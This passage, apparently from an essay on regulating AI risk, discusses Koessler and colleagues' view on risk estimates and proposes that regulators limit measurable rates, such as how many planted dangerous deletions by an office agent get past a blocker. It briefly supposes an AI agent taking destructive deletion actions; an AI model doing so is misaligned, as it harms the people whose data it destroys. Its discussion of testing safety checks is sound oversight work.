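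Koessler and colleagues conclude that, for now, risk estimates should inform, but not determine, decisions about advanced AI. That is sensible for catastrophes but too cautious for many narrower uses. A regulator can require a prescribing system to err in fewer than 1% of cases, because reviewing a few hundred cases can show whether it does. For the office agent, one loss in a million tasks is close to the lowest rate that testing can establish. A regulator could instead limit something easier to measure, such as the share of planted dangerous deletions that get past the blocker, and use a risk model to set that limit.
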